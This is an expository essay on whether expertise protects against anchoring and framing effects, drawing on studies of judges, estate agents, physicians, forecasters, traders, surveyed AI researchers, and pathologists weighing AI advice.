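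Rachlinski and colleagues have since tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found that misleading numbers affected both damages and sentences. In one case, the judges had to set a fine for a business named "Roadhouse 11,866". A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reports that seven of them chose exactly $11,866.

These experiments show that judges are not immune to anchoring, but they don't compare judges with laypeople. Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, compared experts with non-experts on the shoplifting case. The experts were 78 junior lawyers with recent law degrees and some experience in court, and the non-experts were 85 students of other subjects. All of them first spent ten minutes describing a happy or sad event in their lives. They then read the prosecutor's demand for three or nine months, followed by the defence's demand for one month. The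 table shows their average sentences in months.

| Group | Prosecutor demands 3 | Prosecutor demands 9 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers, sad | 4.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Junior lawyers, happy | 5.4 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Students, sad | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Students, happy | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 |

The lawyers' sentences moved by 2.9 months on average and the students' by 1.7, or weights of about 0.48 and 0.28. The lawyers showed no sign of being less susceptible to the anchor, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The lawyers were also more certain of their sentences, at 6.4 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.8 for the students.

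Englich and Soder explain the pattern by selective accessibility. They argue that happy people think less thoroughly and so find fewer reasons to believe the anchor, while experts work through a case in much the same way whatever their mood. Their second study had similar results. In it, students estimated either the height of the Brandenburg Gate or the rent of a student flat, a subject they knew well.

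It would be surprising if being in a good mood and lacking expertise were the best defence against anchoring. The evidence for this is weak, since the key interaction in the first study only just reached significance, with about 20 people in each condition. The finding that the lawyers had no advantage is more credible because it fits the other experiments on sentencing.

### Estate agents and auditors

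In the best-known comparison of experts and amateurs, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) asked estate agents and students to value a house, varying the list price each person saw. The list price affected both groups' valuations. According to Townson's *The Anchoring Effect* (2019), the correlation between the anchor and the estimate was 0.64 for 48 students and 0.60 for 21 agents in the first experiment, and 0.60 for 54 students and 0.52 for 47 agents in the second.

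Researchers often cite this study as evidence that experts and amateurs are equally susceptible to anchoring. The agents' correlations were slightly lower both times, but the samples are far too small to tell whether that was due to chance. The study shows little more than that agents are not immune to anchoring.

The agents also had more reason to use the list price than the lawyers had to use the dice. Orr and Guthrie note that relying on a list price is usually reasonable because it often carries real information about what a house is worth. A seller may know about a damp cellar or a recent offer. Agents make a mistake when they give the price more weight than that information justifies, but we can't tell how much weight was right from the size of the shift in their valuations alone.

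Auditors received a much less informative anchor in a 1981 experiment by Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle, which Orr and Guthrie also describe. One group considered whether management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies, and the other considered whether it occurred in more than 200. Their average estimates were 16.5 and 43.1 per 1,000. The higher anchor more than doubled the estimate, but it was also twenty times as large as the lower one. The anchor's weight was 0.14, less than half that of the wheel of fortune. The auditors' knowledge could explain the difference, but the two experiments used such different questions and anchors that the comparison is only weak evidence.

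### Emergency physicians

A physician's anchor is often a diagnosis rather than a number. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits to American veterans' emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that needs urgent treatment. Before the physician saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and 4.1% of these notes mentioned heart failure.

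The comparison is between visits to the same physician, adjusted for the patient's age, illnesses and other risk factors. When the note mentioned heart failure, physicians tested 8.8% of patients for an embolism, compared with 13.4% when it did not. Embolism tests also came 15.5 minutes later in those visits, and physicians were more likely to order a blood test for heart failure (78.0% against 71.1%).

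Over the next 30 days, physicians diagnosed an embolism in 1.2% of patients whose note mentioned heart failure and 1.1% of the others (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.23 to 0.36 percentage points). Less testing would have been reasonable if the nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly when an embolism was unlikely. But even at the lower end of the interval, the risk would have been only about a fifth lower in patients whose note mentioned heart failure, whereas physicians did about a third less testing on them.

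During the visit, physicians diagnosed an embolism in 0.08% of patients whose note mentioned heart failure, compared with 0.23% of the others. The two groups had similar rates at 30 days, which suggests that the note delayed some diagnoses. Ly and colleagues could not tell whether the delays harmed anyone.

The study's great strength is that it used real patients, but the notes were not randomly assigned. A patient who told the nurse "it's my heart failure again" may have told the physician the same thing, and that account, rather than the note, could have caused the shift. The nurse may also have noticed signs that the records don't include. The study had no comparison group of non-physicians, and it is hard to see how it could have had one.

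A written diagnosis also fits the idea of an anchor less strictly than a number from a pair of dice. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats anchoring as giving too much weight to an early piece of information, and distinguishes it from a change in how people search for and evaluate later evidence. The emergency physicians ordered different tests, so their behaviour could involve both.

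### What the pooled studies show

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled results from 2,177 legal professionals and 6,372 laypeople. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average effect was d = 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople (p = 0.30 for the difference). In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople (p = 0.54). Pooling studies gives a larger sample than any one experiment on professionals, but it usually means comparing people who worked on different cases.

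Professionals moved slightly less in both sets of studies, but neither difference was significant. The first p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from an effect about 0.13 larger in professionals to one about 0.43 smaller, which is compatible with no protection or with quite a lot. The "professionals" included 244 law students, who may have diluted any benefit of experience. Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the overall effects from 0.58 to 0.40 and from 0.91 to 0.62.

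Orr and Guthrie had found a similar pattern in negotiations. Opening figures influenced experienced negotiators less than inexperienced ones, but the evidence for this difference was also weak.

Townson reached the opposite conclusion in a doctoral thesis that combined 84 effects from many fields. The average correlation between the anchor and the estimate was significantly higher in experts (0.50 across 14 effects) than in amateurs (0.38 across 50 effects). Townson suggests that experts compare the anchor more thoroughly with what they know and so recall more facts that fit it. Selective accessibility predicts this when experts think harder.

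The result depends heavily on one experiment. Its 191 doctors saw extreme anchors and had a correlation of 0.73, and they make up about a quarter of all the experts. Without them, the experts' average falls to about 0.43, and more than half of the difference disappears. Townson's separate comparison of legal experts and amateurs (0.44 against 0.36) does not include this experiment, but it apparently includes Englich and Soder's students, who estimated the rent of a student flat, as legal experts.

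Most of the amateurs in the thesis also answered different questions than the experts did. The comparisons below, from Townson's list of effects, are more informative because each comes from a single paper that tested both groups.

| Experts | Non-experts | Correlation, experts | Correlation, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents, first experiment | Students | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Estate agents, second experiment | Students | 0.52 | 0.60 |
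| Finance professionals | Amateurs | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Junior lawyers | Students of other subjects | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Experts anchored less in three of the four comparisons. Only the difference between finance professionals and amateurs was statistically significant, with the professionals anchoring less. The thesis therefore gives little reason to think that expertise generally makes anchoring worse.

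### Knowledge and training

Much larger collections of evidence cover the general public. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten pooled 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compared high anchors with low ones. Those comparisons showed an average effect of about 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. Results varied greatly between studies. Anchoring was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, appeared only incidentally or measured something different from the quantity being estimated. An earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also lists knowledge among the factors that reduced the effect.

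The finding about random numbers makes the dice experiment less worrying, because numbers that people know to be random may have a smaller effect than the famous demonstrations suggest. The estimate from 52 junior lawyers is too imprecise to show whether they do.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested many of these factors in a single preregistered study of 1,968 people, which avoids comparing unrelated experiments. People who said they knew more about a subject anchored less on it. Anchors that carried less information about the answer also had less effect, while extreme anchors and mental distraction increased anchoring. Overall, the results fit insufficient adjustment better than selective accessibility.

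People can misjudge how much they know, but *Knowledge matters* (2013) reports the same pattern with an objective test of knowledge as with self-ratings. It also reports that participants from the United States and India, who answered questions about both countries, tended to anchor less on questions about their own. General intelligence or a careful temperament can't easily explain this difference, because the same people anchored more or less depending on the subject.

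*Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two preregistered experiments that assigned expertise at random, which earlier studies had not done. Participants then judged a quantity by eye. In both experiments, those in the expert condition anchored less than the novices. More extreme anchors had a stronger effect, but the anchor's relevance made no detectable difference.

This is the best evidence that expertise itself reduces anchoring, because random assignment rules out other differences between professionals and students as explanations. The results mostly fit two theories: scale distortion, and the version of insufficient adjustment in which people stop at the edge of a plausible range. Neither has clear support, and selective accessibility fits the results less well.

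The training makes people better at one narrow estimate, which is very different from a career in medicine or law. It is probably closest to a valuer learning what houses sell for, or a radiologist learning to judge the size of a tumour. We can learn much less from it about a judge who knows the law but has no way to find out what the right sentence was.

Claims about what strengthens or weakens anchoring have generally held up less well than anchoring itself. IWM's *The influence of expertise on the anchoring effect*, an early description of the project, reported that relevant anchors had larger effects, but the later paper did not find this. Röseler (2024) describes three replications, with 657 people in total, in which anchoring was robust but distraction and warnings made no difference. The evidence on knowledge is better than most because several methods gave results in the same direction.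 However, it describes group averages, and Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, doubt that tests can measure how susceptible a particular person is.

### Why the results conflict

Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. Knowing more about a country, or practising a visual estimate, narrows the range of answers a person finds plausible. Legal training may not narrow the range of plausible sentences in the same way. Englich reports that experienced judges who read the same shoplifting case gave anything from an acquittal to fifteen months in prison. In Englich and Soder's experiment, the junior lawyers' sentences varied almost as much as the students'. Among participants who saw the same prosecutor's demand and were in the same mood, the standard deviation was 2.0 to 2.9 months for lawyers and 2.3 to 3.3 months for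 students.

If the spread of opinion is a rough guide to each person's own uncertainty, the weighting model predicts similar anchoring in the two groups. The lawyers knew far more about criminal law but weren't much surer of the number. No natural formula converts what someone deserves into years in prison, as noted in the post on The Volokh Conspiracy. Valuers, by contrast, can check their estimates against what the house sells for.

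Studies that define expertise by job title are more likely to miss a benefit than studies that test knowledge of the exact quantity in question. Experts can also seem more susceptible to anchoring than they are, on both Cohen's d and correlations, if their answers vary less. Suppose that a high anchor raises the average sentence by three months in both groups, and that sentences have a standard deviation of three months among laypeople and two among experts. Then d is 1.0 for laypeople and 1.5 for experts, and the correlations are 0.45 and 0.60. That gap is slightly larger than the one in Townson's thesis.

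The relevance of the anchor could explain some of the remaining conflict. An estate agent may give weight to a list price because she knows that sellers usually have reasons for it, while a student may do so because he has nothing else to go on. Their estimates could shift equally far towards the list price, but the agent's shift would be better justified. The same ambiguity arises when the anchor is an AI system's estimate. If experts are better at telling useful numbers from useless ones, their advantage should be largest when the anchor is useless.

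The evidence is mixed on whether relevant anchors influence legal judgments more than irrelevant ones. In Townson's thesis, legal anchors that came with a relevant explanation had a stronger effect than irrelevant ones (0.47 against 0.31), but Bystranowski and colleagues found little difference. The junior lawyers in the dice experiment recognised that the number was irrelevant, yet their judgments still moved toward it. Experts may therefore be unable to ignore an irrelevant number even if they are good at spotting it.

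Adding a second number does not reliably reduce anchoring. Bystranowski and colleagues looked at studies in which the other side offered a competing figure, and found that anchoring was weaker in one set of comparisons and, if anything, stronger in the other. The Volokh Conspiracy post recommends keeping misleading numbers from judges where possible, and otherwise limiting the numbers' influence with well-designed sentencing guidelines.

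### Suspiciously precise numbers

Experts do discount some anchors that amateurs accept. A price of €978,781.63 looks carefully calculated, and many earlier studies, mostly of amateurs, had found that more precise prices were stronger anchors. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this holds for professionals. Its five experiments included 1,320 people and covered negotiations over houses, jewellery, cars and jobs.

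The first experiment compared 223 estate agents, who had worked in the business for an average of 17 years, with 230 people from other professions. Everyone read a detailed description of the same house, with photographs and floor plans. Its list price was either a round €980,000 or a nearby figure with three to eight precise digits. Participants then stated the most they would pay.

For amateurs, each extra digit raised the maximum price by about €30,000. The fitted line rises from about €602,000 for the round price to about €779,000 for the most precise one. For agents, the fitted curve rises from about €641,000 to a peak of about €724,000 at five digits, then falls to about €616,000 at eight. The difference in curvature between agents and amateurs was not quite significant (p = 0.067), but the jewellery experiment found the same pattern.

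Loschelder and colleagues attribute the fall to what agents inferred about the seller. Amateurs took extra digits as a sign that the seller knew what the house was worth. Agents did too, up to a point, but they took a price stated to the cent as a sign of incompetence. In the weighting model, a moderately precise price reduces the variance agents assign to the anchor, and an absurdly precise one increases it. In line with this explanation, the penalty for excessive precision disappeared when the seller gave a convincing reason for the number.

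In *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (2019), a preregistered follow-up with 400 estate agents, excessive precision backfired whether the agents were negotiating over a house or a motor yacht. They presumably knew little about the value of yachts, so the relevant expertise may be their general experience of how competent sellers behave rather than their knowledge of house prices. The effect may be specific to negotiation, since precision had little or no effect in the metastudy of 1,968 people.

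Experts can protect themselves by discounting a suspicious number, but their judgment still depends on how the number is presented. The prices in the first experiment differed from €980,000 by at most about €1,200, or roughly 0.1%. Yet the most that agents would pay varied by more than €100,000 along the fitted curve, depending only on how many digits the seller had used.

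## Forecasters and the effect of scored feedback

Judges rarely find out what the right sentence was, while valuers can compare their estimates with sale prices. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that professionals develop trustworthy intuition only if their environment has stable links between what they can observe and what happens next, and if they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The two started from opposite sides, since Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment and Klein studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders.

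Forecasting is a good field for testing this idea, because some forecasters get scored feedback on hundreds of predictions and others get almost none.

### When experience teaches

A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, because such signs exist and the commander soon sees whether the building falls. A stock trader has less to learn from, because a share's price should already reflect any public information that could predict it, so years of practice may not produce any skill. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

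Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, reached a similar view. He argued that some researchers found experts impressive and others found them poor because they had studied different kinds of work. Livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and accountants did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, which is what Joyce and Biddle asked about in their anchoring experiment.

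All of this is about accuracy, but Kahneman and Klein extend it to susceptibility. They hold that the mechanisms behind biased intuitions operate only when people lack skill, since people who have a skilled response to a task will use it. If so, feedback should reduce framing and anchoring effects, but only on the tasks that people have practised. This would explain why accountants, who are on Shanteau's list of successes, shifted as much as students when choosing between gambles.

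The claim that expertise reduces bias is a little too easy to defend if, whenever experts show a bias, one can say that they lacked skill at that exact task. A fairer test is to take people known to have received good feedback and check whether presentation affects them less.

### What a score can teach

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The organisers graded forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across all possible answers, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, if it happens and 0.7² + 0.7², or 0.98, if it doesn't.

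This is excellent feedback on accuracy, but it would hardly reveal a framing effect. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an unlucky choice of words moves a forecaster from 70% to 60%. Her expected score worsens by only 0.02, from 0.42 to 0.44. Scores vary so much by chance that she would need more than 300 questions like this before the average difference was twice its standard error. Even then, she could not calculate that difference without knowing what she would have forecast under the other wording, which she never sees.

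Scores could still help indirectly, because a forecaster can learn from them how often such events happen and how far off her estimates tend to be. In the weighting model of anchoring, someone with good reason to trust her own estimate gives less weight to a useless number.

But people don't always learn from feedback. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as sure that he understood each candidate.

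### Superforecasters in the laboratory

Each year, the organisers of one tournament team, the Good Judgment Project, named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them into elite teams. Their expertise was in forecasting, and none specialised in all the topics covered. They came from fields as different as law, pharmacy and photography.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates a series of reasoning tests in two online surveys. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively. None of the tests varied a frame, an order or an anchor while keeping the facts the same, so the study is not direct evidence that good forecasters resist these effects.

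The tests mostly measured coherence, meaning whether people's judgments follow the rules of probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Decline a test that can't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
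| Work out the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Work out the chance of HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on all four, although regular forecasters were not significantly worse at declining the useless test. Superforecasters who got the probability problems wrong were generally about as far from the right answer as other people who got them wrong. The superforecasters' advantage therefore seems to have come from knowing or applying Bayes' rule more often, rather than from a better instinct for probabilities.

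The last two rows also hint that wording affects superforecasters. Both problems are about how likely a disease is after a positive result, but the mammogram problem uses percentages and the HIV problem uses counts of people. Superforecasters did 38 points better on the HIV problem, regular forecasters 31 points and undergraduates 33. This is not a framing experiment, because the problems also have different numbers and the HIV one requires less arithmetic. However, if superforecasters habitually translated every description into a standard form, the easier format should have helped them less than it helped the undergraduates, and their gain was larger.

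In the closest thing to a framing test, participants judged what probability words such as "likely" and "doubtful" conveyed in statements about events, for example that China was "likely" to take over a shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014. Earlier research had found that people take a "good chance" of cancer to mean a higher probability than a "good chance" of rain. This reverses the usual framing experiment by keeping the phrase the same and changing the facts. Mellers and colleagues found that the event influenced superforecasters' interpretations of these words about as much as other people's.

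Superforecasters were more precise about what each phrase could mean. Their plausible range for "almost certain" was 20 percentage points wide in both surveys, compared with 33 and 39 for undergraduates. Mellers and colleagues reasonably count this as greater consistency, but a narrow range can still shift with context.

### Selection, training and feedback

Even if superforecasters did resist framing effects, it would be hard to attribute this to the feedback. Superforecasters scored higher than average forecasters on tests of intelligence and active open-mindedness, and about two thirds had postgraduate degrees. They also worked in lively teams, whereas the regular forecasters in the comparison worked alone and had no training in probability.

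Regular forecasters had also received scores, because they competed in the same tournaments. Feedback therefore can't easily explain why superforecasters did better, except that superforecasters answered more questions and updated their answers more often, which gave them more to learn from. The gap between regular forecasters and undergraduates is closer to a test of feedback, and on some questions it was small (49% against 44% on the HIV problem). But any of three other differences could account for that gap. The forecasters all had degrees, their average age was 37 rather than 20, and they had chosen to spend their free time forecasting.

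The tournament data show that selecting the top 2% of forecasters picked out real skill. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average the next year, but it improved. The organisers had also moved them into elite teams, though, so the data don't show how much of the improvement came from talent and how much from better teammates.

The effect of training is easier to isolate because the organisers assigned it at random. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a module on probabilistic reasoning, avoiding biases and taking the "outside view" (starting from how similar cases turned out). A short course of this kind improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. Ordinary forecasters working in teams beat the average of the crowd by a similar amount. No matching group made the same forecasts without scores,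 so the tournament can't show how much feedback added.

It is also unclear how much better these generalists are than specialists. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by about 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls this a common misconception, because the 30% figure is for the project's best method of combining forecasts, not for the superforecasters themselves. In the best study the review found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

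### Detailed scenarios

Political experts make many long-range predictions and seldom find out clearly whether they were right. Philip Tetlock's research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) calls the first large-scale geopolitical forecasting exercise, found that experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than newspaper readers'. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, arguing that history is too complex to predict so far ahead. Later forecasting tournaments don't refute their argument, because the outcomes of their questions were usually known within months.

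Tetlock also found that experts judged an outcome more likely after breaking it down into detailed scenarios. For example, an expert might give Quebec a 20% chance of leaving Canada, but when asked about four separate routes to independence, give each a 10% chance, for a total of 40%. When experts did this for every possible outcome, their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

This is close to a framing effect, although thinking through scenarios can also reveal possibilities the expert had overlooked. The sum is harder to justify, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%.

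Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were the most prone to this, though they were otherwise the better forecasters. People who can imagine many outcomes also readily find each one plausible. Superforecasters are unusually open-minded too, so their accuracy doesn't guarantee that they would be unaffected by unpacking. Checking that the probabilities add up to 100% would catch the problem and requires no special talent.

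### Financial professionals

Traders and fund managers get more feedback than almost anyone, but much of it is noise. Markku Kaustia and colleagues (2008) tested large samples of financial professionals and students to see whether an initial value influenced their estimates of long-term stock returns. The anchoring effect was much smaller in the professionals but didn't disappear. This is probably the comparison of finance professionals with amateurs in Townson's thesis.

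Scored feedback may explain little of this result. A professional who knows what shares have returned over the past century has a narrower range of plausible answers, and she could have read those figures in a book. Knowing the past average requires no skill at predicting the market, so the result is compatible with Kahneman and Klein's low opinion of stock-picking. It also fits the evidence from the previous section that knowledge of the exact quantity protects people from anchors.

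Michael Haigh and John List (2005) found the opposite pattern when they gave professional traders from Chicago and a group of students a series of bets. Each bet had a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two-in-three chance of losing it, for an average gain of a sixth of the stake. Some participants bet and saw the result one round at a time. Others committed to their bets for three rounds and saw the combined result.

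A single round of the bet loses money 67% of the time, but three rounds together lose money only 30% of the time, because one win more than covers two losses. People who dislike losses should therefore find the bet more attractive when they see three rounds at once. Both students and traders did bet more in that case, and the difference was larger among traders.

People who committed for three rounds also gave up the chance to adjust their bets, so the manipulation changed more than the description. But that loss of flexibility can't easily explain why they bet more, or why traders reacted more strongly. Traders may have learned to watch each day's losses closely, which helps them stay solvent but would make them more sensitive to how often they see results. If so, frequent feedback could strengthen a framing effect. This is only one experiment, but it counts against the idea that a job with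 constant scores makes people generally resistant to how information is presented.

### Question wording in surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers know their subject very well but rarely get scores for predictions about it. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". It defines the first as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second as the point when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

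The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50% chance. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These forecasts are now outdated. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer survey from 2024, and expectations have changed a lot since then. According to Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, more than half of the staff at the AI company Anthropic think that by 2030 AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work. But the size of the gap between the answers to the two questions is still informative, because the definitions seem to imply that there should be no gap. A machine that can do every task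 better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers expected it decades later.

One reply is that the questions have different content. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If the survey question had been about deployment, a long gap would make sense, since employers, regulators and customers can be slow to adopt a technology that works. However, the survey's definition refers to machines that "could be built", so it concerns feasibility, not adoption.

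A better reply is that many respondents thought about adoption anyway, or that they see an occupation as more than a list of tasks. People answering about full automation also first considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of jobs that would be hard to automate. Only the question about machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap is therefore probably a mixture of framing, order and differences in meaning. I would be surprised if differences in meaning accounted for all 69 years, but we can't separate the three effects with this survey.

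Comparing fixed-year questions with fixed-probability questions is a cleaner test, because both ask about the same event. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a set chance of happening, such as 50%, while others gave the probability that it would happen by a set year. Someone who names 2043 as the year for a 50% chance should answer "50%" when asked about 2043. However, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years implied later dates than those who named years.

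Part of that difference could come from the analysis. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts had to fit a curve to each set before combining them. Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 35% within 50 years. She did not give a year for a 50% chance, so the year assigned to her depends on how the analyst extends the curve.

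Some questions were much less sensitive to wording than those that produced the 69-year gap. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey partly by arguing that different versions of a question about human extinction produced similar answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the version.

The surveys show that AI researchers are susceptible to question wording, but they had no lay comparison group, so they can't show whether researchers are as susceptible as other people. They also can't show whether scoring the researchers' forecasts would have made them less susceptible. Kahneman and Klein would expect these results from specialists who predict distant events without feedback, but philosophers also lack feedback, and they may respond to wording for quite different reasons.

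### Accuracy about AI progress

A forecaster whose answers don't change with the wording of a question might still be wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

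The AI researchers made a larger mistake about mathematics. In the 2024 survey, their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that AI agents had found to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the scores by more on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%).

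Superforecasters may have done badly on AI because they learned to forecast on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often right. That habit would have earned good scores in the tournaments but poor ones in a field that was speeding up. If so, the feedback prepared them for geopolitical questions but not for AI, much as Kahneman and Klein's account of skill would predict.

Todd's own forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress, which he attributes to two errors. He had placed his estimates about halfway between the older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

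## Specialists reviewing AI advice

A specialist who reviews AI output often sees the system's answer before she has settled on her own, so it can act as an anchor, though usually an informative one. She should move toward it only when it is probably better than her own view, but she often can't tell whether it is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias: acting on a system's wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. Researchers have observed automation bias in settings such as aviation.

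### Weight of advice

Researchers often measure how far people follow advice with this formula:

*weight of advice* = (*final* − *first*) ÷ (*advice* − *first*)

Suppose a pathologist thinks that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, an AI system estimates 50%, and she settles on 40%. She has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so her weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. This weight is *w* in the weighting model of anchoring, in which she should give a weight of 0.5 to an independent adviser who is as accurate as she is.

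People give advice an average weight of about 0.3, according to research reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions*, but general practitioners gave an algorithm's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54.

A specialist who gives AI advice a sensible weight can still let serious errors through. Suppose the pathologist's own estimates are always 10 points off, as often too high as too low, and the AI is exactly right on nine images out of ten but 40 points too high on the tenth. If she always moves halfway to the AI's number, her error falls to 5 points on the nine images but rises to an average of 20 on the tenth. Her average error over all ten falls from 10 to 6.5, so she is right to use the system, even though it doubles her average error on the image where the patient most needed her to disagree with it.

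Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off when they added explanations to AI advice in an experiment where 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The net gain, weighted by how often the AI was right or wrong, was about 3.3 points. A hospital that looked only at this average would keep the explanations and might never notice that they made the AI's mistakes harder to catch. Khanna and colleagues think this happens because the explanations are equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong.

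DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a similar warning from a newer experiment with primary care physicians and laypeople, in which explanations did more harm than good in some situations.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. Pathologists routinely make such estimates because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

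With the AI's help, the average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. In a regression predicting each person's final estimate, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, participants switched from the correct side to the wrong one after wrong advice, and in 29 they switched from the wrong side to the correct one after correct advice. The slight excess of new errors over corrections could easily be due to chance. It is also compatible with the fall in average error, since estimates can move closer to the truth on most images but to the wrong side of 25% on a few.

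The study's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 judgments, including those in which the AI was right or the pathologist was initially wrong. Among cases where the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, the rate of overturned judgments must therefore be higher than 7%. Time pressure did not change the number of overturned judgments, which was 19 both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

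The weight of 0.44 probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because after two weeks a pathologist reassesses the image as well as revising her old estimate. If she never looked at the AI's number and her errors on the two occasions were unrelated, her second estimate would tend to be lower and closer to the truth whenever her first was too high by chance. The AI's number would also tend to be closer to the truth, so the regression would attribute her change to the AI. If she and the AI were equally accurate, the regression would give the AI a weight of about 0.5 even though it had no influence on her.

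The same features of an image mislead real pathologists both times, so their errors are surely related and the exaggeration is smaller than this. The improvement in accuracy also suggests that people used the advice. But a group that estimated twice without AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 was due to the advice.

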